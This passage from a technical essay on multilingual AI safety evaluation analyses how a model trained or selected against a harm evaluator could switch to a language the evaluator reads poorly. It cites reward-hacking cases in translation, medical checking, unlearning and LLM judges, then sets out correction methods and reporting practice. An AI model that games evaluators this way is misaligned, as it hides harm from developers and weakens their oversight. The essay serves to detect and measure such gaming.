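Raising the penalty for a flag from 2 to 3 would also remove the incentive, since the expected reward for a harmful answer in L would then be −0.2. But the larger penalty would apply to false positives too. In a language with a false-positive rate of 0.20, the expected reward for a harmless answer worth 1 would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, which could push the model away from that language or towards refusing harmless requests.

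The example also assumes that the model can only comply or refuse. If a safe reply that still helps the user scored 0.5, it would score higher than the harmful answer in L.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two rewards of this kind that the Qwen Team used to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. The first gave 1 point if the guard rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal earns the maximum under this reward, so the model gains nothing by switching languages. The model learned to refuse about 96% of requests.

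The second reward used a helpfulness score from another model, but capped it at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. This reward could create the incentive. If harmful answers had a helpfulness score of 0 when unflagged, they would score higher on average than refusals whenever the guard's recall was below 0.5, as in the example above. In practice, the model learned to give safe replies that were not refusals. Without step-by-step reasoning, it refused 5.3% of requests, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of its answers safe.

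A language-model judge rated only 86.5% of the same answers safe. The two evaluators' ratings were even further apart before the training, so this gap is not evidence that the model had learned to exploit an evaluator. The team did not score the results with Qwen3Guard itself, in case the model had learned to exploit it. The published results of this experiment cover safety, refusals and general ability, but not the language of the answers.

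### Training has to come across the language first

Reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that the model never produces. If a model writes in L in 0.1% of its attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁶) will include at least one answer in L, or about 160 groups in 10,000. If the model wrote in L only once in a million attempts, 10,000 groups would probably include no answers in L.

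A single harmful answer that the evaluator misses can have a large effect on training. Suppose a group contains 15 refusals and one such answer in L. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each refusal gets −0.26. If the evaluator flags the answer instead, its advantage is −3.87. With a recall of 0.40, the evaluator misses three harmful answers in L for every two it flags, so training favours L on average.

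Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed this process in a simplified model, which treats a language model as a mixture of fixed behaviours. In one version, training changes the share wᵢ of behaviour i as follows:

rate of change of wᵢ = wᵢ × (Rᵢ − R̄)

Here Rᵢ is the behaviour's average reward and R̄ is the average reward over the mixture. A behaviour with above-average reward gains share, slowly at first if it is rare, and a behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the mixture eventually concentrates on the behaviours with the highest average reward.

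They also tested the idea with reasoning languages. They taught a small Gemma model to answer questions tagged A and refuse those tagged B when reasoning in English, and to do the reverse when reasoning in Chinese. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on B questions only, rewarding correct final answers.

| Questions | Reasoning in Chinese, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
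| Tagged B (used in training) | 42% → 97% | 38% → 87% |
| Tagged A (not used) | 40% → 95% | 55% → 11% |

The reward had no term for language, but the model switched almost entirely to Chinese, even on questions where this made it refuse. The switch did not require intent or knowledge of how answers were scored. The experiment is deliberately artificial, since the researchers made Chinese necessary for success and the model already used it 42% of the time. It is evidence that a reward can favor a language indirectly, but not that this is likely in ordinary training.

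### The closest documented cases

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scorer to earn a high reward. The largest language switch caused by reward hacking comes from translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used scores from MetricX to train models to translate. MetricX rates a translation from −25 to 0 by comparing it with the source text, but does not check whether it is in the requested language. MetricX gave −2.36, close to a perfect score, to a Korean translation of a sentence that should have been translated into Chinese.

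When MetricX was the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The researchers then gave the lowest score, −25, to any translation in the wrong language, and the share fell to 3.96%. Some of the wrong-language output may have been reworded source text, which was another way to get a good score.

MetricX did not account for which language was requested, so the model could probably score better by writing in a language it was better at. The argument about harm is different because a harm penalty would have to push the model towards a language that the evaluator reads less well.

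A medical case is closer because it has a penalty and an evaluator designed for English. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to search medical literature and answer questions. In one version, GPT-4o mini split each answer into claims and checked them against the retrieved evidence. A contradicted claim counted against the answer 1.5 times as much as a supported claim counted for it.

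The model found a series of shortcuts. It first cut its answers from an average of 394 characters to 130, which left fewer claims to contradict. After the researchers penalised very short answers, it stopped searching in 98% of cases. They then added a bonus for searching. When they also limited the number of searches and checks, the model began answering in Chinese. In one configuration, 64.4% of its answers were in Chinese. Adding "Always respond in English" to the prompt stopped this.

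Ji and colleagues describe the switch as a way to evade the checker's English-only prompt, but the reward design casts doubt on this explanation. A claim that the checker could not assess would count as neutral and leave the reward unchanged, while a supported claim in English would raise it. Switching would therefore increase the reward only if the checker rated Chinese claims as supported or often rated English ones as contradicted. The second seems unlikely, because the same checker rated 86% of the claims as supported in a version of the model without the search limits. The researchers also ran each configuration only once and consider the switch specific to Qwen's multilingual training. Ordinary drift towards Chinese may explain part of the switch.

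Another case involves a penalty on private information. In unlearning, developers train a model to stop reproducing particular facts. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2 7B details about fictional people in five languages, then trained it to make some of the English answers less likely. Afterwards, the model answered mostly in Chinese, whether the question was in English, German, Korean or Russian.

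The standard test compares an answer's wording with a reference answer in the language of the question. By this measure, the model gave none of the English facts it was supposed to forget. When ChatGPT judged the answers by meaning instead, it found that the model still gave 43% of them. The standard test also gave a score of 0% for the English facts the model was supposed to keep, compared with 90% by meaning, so a developer who checked both sets would have noticed a problem.

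Hwang and colleagues suggest that the penalty made English words less likely and left words with the same meaning in other languages as "escape routes". Two of their other results support this explanation. Llama 3.1 switched to Spanish on English questions, while Llama 2, which has weaker multilingual abilities, stayed in English. Including all five languages in the unlearning data nearly eliminated the switching in Qwen2. The published scores suggest there were only 14 questions per language in the set to be forgotten, so the 43% is rough. Unlearning lowers the probability of specific text directly, so the model does not have to come across the other language by chance, as it would in reinforcement learning.

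A model can also exploit a judge without changing language. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 training steps, the model's judged accuracy on a separate test jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a sample of 150 answers from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", which often led GPT-4o to accept wrong answers.

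To check this explanation, Su reformatted other models' answers in a similar style without changing the content, which raised their scores by 7 to 13 percentage points. Scoring the same answers five times gave almost identical results, so repeating a measurement would not have revealed the error. The exploit appeared in only one of the 16 training runs, and it did not reappear after Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a short prompt.

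Older studies provide evidence that a harm score can change the kind of language a model writes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that methods for reducing toxic output steered models away from African-American English, because toxicity datasets often associate this dialect with toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that automatic scores still rated output as more toxic after prompts in African-American English, while human raters found similar levels for both dialects. In these studies, the models moved away from a dialect that the evaluators flagged too often, whereas under the argument about missed harm we would expect a move towards a language that they flag too rarely.

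None of these cases tests that prediction directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same harm penalty but different evaluators, one with high recall in L and one with low recall in L. If the copy trained with the low-recall evaluator wrote more harmful answers in L, the difference in recall would be the likely cause.

### Selecting a model with a flawed test

Developers also use harm rates to choose between training methods or checkpoints (saved versions of a model). This can favour models that answer in a language the evaluator reads badly, even if the evaluator was not used in training.

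Suppose checkpoint A gives harmful answers to 15% of requests, all in English, and checkpoint B gives harmful answers to 20%, half of them in L. If the evaluator has a recall of 0.90 in English and 0.40 in L, and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the measured harm rate is 15.2% for A and 14.6% for B. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lower measured rate will choose B, the more harmful one. B may have started using L for an unrelated reason, such as harder mathematics problems or faulty training data.

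Selection usually exerts less pressure than training, because it can only choose among existing models, whereas training can keep changing a model until it passes. An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates the difference with a test for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who keeps only a model that passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains models to pass an easily fooled test, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the misaligned models learn to pass too.

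The advantage of selection depends on how good the test is. In another example from the post, 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Selection then raises the chance of getting an aligned model to just 2%. In practice, repeated selection also starts to resemble training, because developers use test results to decide what to try next. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that developers have to decide which ones to hold back for testing.

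Training and selection can also compound each other. Only one of Su's 16 runs learned to exploit the judge, but a developer who kept the run with the highest judged accuracy would have picked that one.

### Would a language check prevent it?

A large enough penalty for answering in the wrong language removes the incentive in the example. Some developers already reward language consistency for other reasons. *Magistral* (2025) describes a bonus of 0.1 for keeping the problem, reasoning and answer in one language. Losing this bonus would not offset the gain of 0.2 in the example, though the two rewards use different scales.

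Models can also exploit the language check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) discusses M-Thinker, a training method that combines a yes-or-no language check with a reward from a stronger judge model. The trained model often filled its reasoning with Chinese and English words, apparently using just enough of the target language to pass the check. Liu and colleagues found that their language identification tool worked poorly on mixed-language translations, so they added a second tool to find and mask the foreign words.

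A wrong-language penalty might also miss answers in a language that the software cannot identify. The reward in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) omits its language term when the language label is unknown, and a penalty that worked this way would not apply to those answers. The harm evaluator may well be weak in such a language too.

How the language check enters the reward also matters. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the rest of the reward by a language score between 0 and 1, so a good answer in the wrong language can get a reward of 0. This works well when the rest of the reward is positive, but with a harm penalty, multiplying by 0 would cancel the penalty too. A harmful answer in L would then get 0, the same as a refusal, whether or not the evaluator flagged it.

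Adding the language score to the reward avoids that problem but can reward bad answers. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when the correctness and language scores were added together, wrong answers received 63.1% of the combined positive reward, because they still got credit for being in the right language. Giving language credit only to correct answers reduced that share to zero.

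Developers can look for such gaps before training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a draft of its own reward first and found three ways to exploit it.

### How likely is it in practice?

The strongest reason for doubt is that models usually drift towards languages that dominated their training, which evaluators tend to read well. Models also tend to write less useful answers in low-resource languages. If a harmful answer in L is worth 0.6 instead of 1, the model benefits from switching only when the evaluator's recall is below 0.3.

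But a model's dominant language can still be one that its evaluator handles poorly. Qwen models switched to Chinese in both the medical and the unlearning cases, and the medical checker's prompt was written for English. A switch is therefore most plausible when a multilingual model trains against an evaluator built mainly for English. Recent multilingual classifiers handle explicit harm in Chinese and Spanish almost as well as in English, so a model would gain less by switching to those languages.

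Users and developers who read a sample of the answers would probably notice if a model answered English questions in Swahili. Anthropic found and investigated the unexpected language switches in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But reinforcement learning often relies on automated scores, and a switch that happens only on harmful requests could be rare in ordinary use.

Stronger judges reduce the incentive by catching more harm in every language. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models against weaker and stronger judges in medicine and science, then checked the results with three judges from other model families. Stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. The study did not vary the language, and a judge that is strong in English may still be weak in L.

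An answer in L would not look unusual to users or fail a language check if the request were also in L. A model trained on requests in several languages could learn to refuse harmful requests in English and comply with those in L, always answering in the language of the request. In the example, a harmful answer in L would keep its expected reward of +0.2, because no wrong-language penalty would apply. This is probably the more realistic risk, since the model would not have to switch languages.

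## How should harm be measured when an answer may come in any language?

A developer can measure harm in any language where people can read and label a sample of the answers. The developer can use the labels to find how often the evaluator errs in that language, and then correct the measured rate with a short formula. If the evaluator misses most of the harm, the corrected rate becomes so uncertain that the human labels alone give a better estimate. With either method, the developer has to know what language each answer is in and count failed answers separately from refusals.

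### Recording the language and script of every answer

A language label for every answer lets the developer notice when the mix of languages changes and apply the right error rates. Language identification software can supply the labels, but it makes predictable mistakes.

*GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) describes a language identifier trained on more than 1,800 languages. GlotLID breaks a text into overlapping strings of two to five characters and averages the lists of numbers it has learned for them. A linear classifier turns this average into a probability for every language, and the text is labelled with the most probable one. Users can also set a minimum probability, below which the text counts as "undetermined". Raising this minimum from 0 to 0.5 cut the average rate at which a language's label went to text in other languages from 0.42% to 0.13%. It also lowered the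 average F1 from 91.7 to 88.7, because GlotLID left undetermined some text that it had previously labelled correctly.

A short text gives the classifier few strings to work with. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test from web text labelled by native speakers and threw out lines of fewer than ten characters because many had no identifiable language. Even without those lines, GlotLID's F1 averaged only 68.6 over the 96 languages it covers, compared with 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences. Using a general-purpose language model instead doesn't solve the problem. Across several tests combined, GPT-5 came close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but did much worse on African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

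Many of the errors are confusions between closely related languages. In tests by Kargaran and colleagues, GlotLID labelled 693 sentences in Awadhi, a language of northern India, as Hindi, and 829 sentences in Najdi Arabic as Standard Arabic. It can also make serious errors when a script is missing from its training data. For example, it labelled some text in the Cherokee script as Mandarin.

Most language identifiers give each text one label, which doesn't work for answers that mix languages. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) ran identifiers on sentences that combine two languages and checked whether both were among the two most probable languages for each sentence. The best result was 16%, from one identifier on Basque and Spanish. For English and Hindi, every identifier scored below 1%.

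Newer software labels each word separately. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) report an average accuracy of 93.2% over 11 language pairs, compared with 71.6% for the best older tool. The training data and this test draw on the same collection of mixed text, which may inflate the result, but the new tool also did better on a separate collection (94.5% against 85.6%). Neither test included an African or Indian language.

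The language of romanised text is even harder to identify. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, so a developer cannot assume that an answer in Latin script is in a European language. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (2023) found that almost no identifier of the time supported romanised Indian languages, and that a simple linear classifier did poorly on them. Romanisation also removes the difference in script that normally separates Hindi from Urdu, which share much of their vocabulary. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) shows that people spell even a single shared word in several ways.

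Recording the script separately therefore helps, because software can identify it directly from the characters. An answer in Latin letters whose language is undetermined may be romanised, mixed or garbled, and a person should look at it.

Even a good identifier can be misleading about rare languages. Kargaran and colleagues give the example of a language that makes up 1% of a collection. If the identifier also gives that language's label to 1% of the other text, about half of the text with the label will be in another language. If 2% of a model's answers are suddenly labelled as Swahili, a developer should read some of them before concluding that the model has started to write in Swahili.

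Most model answers are longer and cleaner than web text, so language identifiers should make fewer errors on them. The exceptions are short, confused or garbled answers, which often determine whether a low harm rate is meaningful.

### Scoring the original or a translation

An evaluator can score an answer in its original language or after it is translated into English. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on toxic text in 17 languages, using 27 combinations of translation systems and evaluators. For classifiers, it measured the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The judge gave only verdicts, not scores, so the study used its accuracy instead.

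| Method without translation | Languages where translating first did better |
|---|---|
| Best available classifier not trained on that dataset | 13 of 16 |
| One multilingual classifier, used with and without translation | 12 of 16 |
| Best classifier trained on that dataset | 3 of 7 |
| Small language-model judge (Llama 3.1 8B), low-resource languages | 6 of 7 |

Translation is therefore a good choice when nobody has trained a classifier on similar text in the language. When such a classifier existed, it usually did better than translation. Llama 3.1 8B did both the translating and the judging, so it is surprising that it apparently judged text in low-resource languages better when it translated the text first. A conventional English classifier did better still on the same translations in most of those languages.

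Translation helped classifiers more in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it may help least in the languages where evaluators are weakest.

The figure of 13 out of 16 may slightly overstate how well translation did, since Bell and colleagues picked the best combination in each language after seeing the results, and they had more combinations to pick from with translation. The similar result with a single classifier suggests that this did not matter much. A larger limitation is that people wrote the texts, mostly as online comments, so the results may not apply to long answers from a model. The measure for classifiers also does not depend on the threshold for flagging a text, so it does not show how translation would change recall at a particular threshold.

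Translation can also lose harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic text, most often in Thai. If the evaluator then scores the refusal instead of the answer, a harmful answer will probably count as safe. Further training on translation data fixed the refusals in every case that human annotators checked, though it improved the scores mainly in high-resource languages. Bell and colleagues point out that many slurs and taboos have no direct equivalent in another language. A fluent translation could also hide a failure by turning a garbled answer into readable English.

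Some evidence favours translating answers before judging them, but in the ten-language jailbreak study described earlier, the researchers gave GPT-4o the original answers because it seemed to label them more accurately. A developer can choose between the two methods for a particular evaluator by scoring the human-labelled sample both ways and keeping the method whose recall exceeds its false-positive rate by more. If the answers are translated, the error rates depend on both the translator and the evaluator, so the developer has to measure them again when either one changes.

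### Keeping unreadable answers out of the safe count

An evaluation needs separate labels for harmful answers, refusals, failed answers and unreadable answers. An answer is unreadable if neither the evaluator nor anyone on the team can tell what it says. A failed answer is evidence about the model's ability, but an unreadable one may contain detailed harmful instructions in a language nobody on the team knows.

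If unreadable answers count as safe, the measured harm rate falls whenever a model switches to a language the team cannot read. It is better to report the number of unreadable answers and the range of possible harm rates, as described earlier for unusable answers. The only way to narrow that range is to find someone who can read the answers.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks. These models may have resisted the attacks, refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak, or failed to understand the rewritten request. Evaluator errors could also have produced the result. Counting refusals and failures separately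 would help to distinguish these explanations. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe," Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

TukaBench and the joint test by government institutes both found that judges often confuse refusals with failures. Human annotators therefore need to check the refusal and failure labels as well as the harmful ones.

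### Correcting the measured rate

Once a developer knows the evaluator's recall and false-positive rate in a language, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true harm rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The numerator removes the flags that the evaluator would raise even if every answer were harmless. The denominator corrects for the measured rate rising by less than a point with each additional percentage point of true harm.

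If the measured rate is 9.6%, recall is 0.40 and the false-positive rate is 0.02, the true rate is (0.096 − 0.02) ÷ (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.076 ÷ 0.38 = 20%. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are harmful, but the evaluator flags only 80 of them, along with 16 harmless ones.

To find the evaluator's error rates, people have to label both the answers it flagged and the ones it didn't. Checking only the flagged answers shows how many are false alarms, but not how much harm the evaluator missed. In this example, a sample of 100 unflagged answers would contain about 13 harmful ones. The annotators should not see the evaluator's verdicts, although they could in the joint test.

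*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes an evaluator better than random guessing. It fails if the evaluator's recall is no higher than its false-positive rate. It also cannot recover harm from a measured rate of zero, which would give an impossible true rate of −5% with the error rates above.

### Why low recall makes the result uncertain

Error rates from a sample are only estimates, and the correction magnifies their errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

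variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² × r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r − f)²

Here p is the measured rate among n answers, h is the corrected rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. People labelled m₁ harmful answers and m₀ harmless ones to estimate r and f. The 95% interval is h ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Dividing by (r − f)² makes the interval much wider when recall is low.

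The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers, with a true harm rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.02. People have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to estimate the error rates.

| Recall | Measured rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19.6% | 20% | 16% to 24% |
| 0.40 | 9.6% | 20% | 11% to 29% |
| 0.10 | 3.6% | 20% | 0% to 54% |

With a recall of 0.10, the corrected rate is almost useless. The paper also recommends an adjustment for small samples, which changes the interval for a recall of 0.40 to about 9–28%.

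Scoring more answers narrows the interval only slightly. At a recall of 0.40, it would still extend about 8 points on either side even if the evaluator scored unlimited answers, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. Labelling 400 answers of each kind instead of 100 would narrow the original interval to 14–26%.

If recall is low enough, it is better to skip the correction and use the human labels directly. Suppose people label 200 answers chosen at random, and 20% are harmful. The table compares two ways of using these labels, assuming the evaluator can score as many further answers as needed.

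| Use of the 200 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Estimate the harm rate directly | ±5.5 points |
| Correct an evaluator with a recall of 0.90 | ±2.9 points |
| Correct an evaluator with a recall of 0.40 | ±9.2 points |

The good evaluator halves the margin, while the poor one widens it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when an evaluator is worth using. One that is equally accurate on both kinds of answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often when the true rate is far from 50%. None of seven recent evaluators met this condition on a test of which answers people prefer, although GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier test. An evaluator might therefore be worth using in English but not in Yoruba, where the money would be better spent on annotators.

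### How researchers have used such corrections

Researchers have begun to correct the verdicts of language-model judges this way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. GPT-4.1 mini's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models tested, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

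*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4, which had judged whether the comments in 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers used 164 labelled pairs to estimate its recall at 87% and its false-positive rate at 3%. To get an interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data. When the measured rate was below the false-positive rate, they set the corrected rate to zero. The main assumption, which they state, is that the judge's error rates are the same across all the pairs. For harm rates, a change of language is likely to break this assumption, so each language needs its own error-rate estimates.

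*Catching One in Five* applied the formula to a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in commercial transaction agents. A measured rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact error rates. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration because recall was calculated over types of defects, while the measured rate is a share of conversation turns.

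Correcting for only one kind of error can make a measurement less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies attack success rates by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms, and in one comparison it moved the attack with the highest measured success rate to the lowest. But it does not add back the harm the judge missed. In the example with a measured rate of 9.6% and a true rate of 20%, precision is 83%, so this correction would lower the estimate to 8%, further from the true rate.

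### When error rates come from another model

Because human labels are expensive, a developer may want to measure an evaluator's error rates once per language and use them for every model, but this works only if the evaluator has the same error rates on every model's answers. Suppose two models each give harmful answers in language L to 20% of requests. The evaluator catches 40% of the first model's harmful answers and 60% of the second's, because the second model writes more explicitly. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the second model's measured rate is 13.6%. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates gives 31%, so the second model wrongly appears to give harmful answers about one and a half times as often as the first.

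Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it judges. When Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers from two smaller models, the gap between its recall and its false-positive rate was 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's error rates for both put the wrong model ahead on biology, with apparent confidence. The error rates were much more alike on mathematics. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap for each model and sharing error rates only after checking that they are similar.

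He also tested an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the evaluator to refine them:

estimated rate = harm rate in the human-labelled sample + λ × (evaluator's rate on all answers − evaluator's rate on the sample)

The number λ sets how much weight the evaluator gets. The method uses the value of λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor evaluator gets little weight and the estimate stays close to what the human labels alone would give. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable with evaluators that were too weak for the Rogan–Gladen formula.

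*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the Rogan–Gladen formula because PPI++ can be biased when harmful answers are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set. Both arguments are sound, and the choice depends on how the sample was chosen. If people label a random sample of the answers under test, PPI++ is safer. If they label a collection with extra harmful answers, which is a cheaper way to measure recall, only the Rogan–Gladen formula is suitable.

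### Comparing models within each language

Evaluators should compare two models or checkpoints separately in each language, because an overall rate also depends on the mix of languages. Another reason, given in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), is that the effect of language on a score depends on which model judges it. A judge that is strict in one language can be lenient in another, so changing the judge can change which system appears better.

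The developer should group results in the main comparison by the language of the request, which the developer controls. Grouping only by the language of the answer can mislead, because the model determines that language. In the earlier example, 100 of the 200 harmful answers moved from English to L, so the harm rate among English answers fell from 20% to 11%, even though the model was just as harmful as before. It is better to correct the rate in each answer language and then combine the results, weighted by the number of answers in each language.

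Each language also needs the same number of attempts per request, because extra attempts raise the success rate.

If measured harm falls from one checkpoint to the next and the mix of languages has changed, the developer can test whether the fall is real:

1. Put the same requests to both checkpoints again, with the same instruction to answer in a particular language.
2. Check that the answers are in that language, since models often ignore such instructions.
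3. Have people label a sample from each checkpoint, and score all the answers again with a second evaluator or after back-translation.

If the fall disappears when both checkpoints answer in the same language, the change of language probably caused it. If it remains, the next check is whether refusals or failures replaced the harmful answers. The instruction can change how a model behaves, as the retrieval experiment by Nawal and colleagues showed, so these results should appear beside the original ones.

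### What to report

Many multilingual safety tests publish only overall scores. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found that averages often hid differences between languages. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu recommend reporting results separately for each language and giving equal attention to false positives. Their ratings of individual benchmarks are less certain, because one of them did the scoring and a second rating of 12 benchmarks matched the first exactly only 51% of the time.

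The table uses invented figures to show what a full report might look like. A developer puts 1,000 harmful requests in language L to an older and a newer checkpoint, first without specifying the language of the answer and then with an instruction to answer in L. The developer estimates the error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless human-labelled answers in each language, after checking that the rates are similar for both checkpoints. The shares of refused and failed answers come from human labels, and all percentages exclude unreadable answers.

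| | Older, no instruction | Newer, no instruction | Older, told to use L | Newer, told to use L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in English / in L | 1,000 / 0 | 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 1,000 |
| Unreadable answers | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Evaluator's recall | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Evaluator's false-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Measured harm rate | 19.6% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
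| Corrected harm rate | 20% | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| 95% interval | 16% to 24% | 7% to 25% | 8% to 25% | 8% to 25% |
| Refused | 72% | 64% | 64% | 63% |
| Failed | 8% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

After correction, harm falls from 20% to 16%, well within the margin of error. A report that gave only the measured rate would show it falling by more than half, from 19.6% to 8.1%. The newer checkpoint also refuses less often and fails more often. When both checkpoints answer in L, their results are almost the same, so the newer one appears to have changed the language it answers in rather than become safer.

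The intervals for L are too wide to rule out a real difference of several points. Since recall in L is only 0.40, the developer would learn more by having people label 300 randomly chosen answers from each run in L. This would narrow each interval to about four points on either side.
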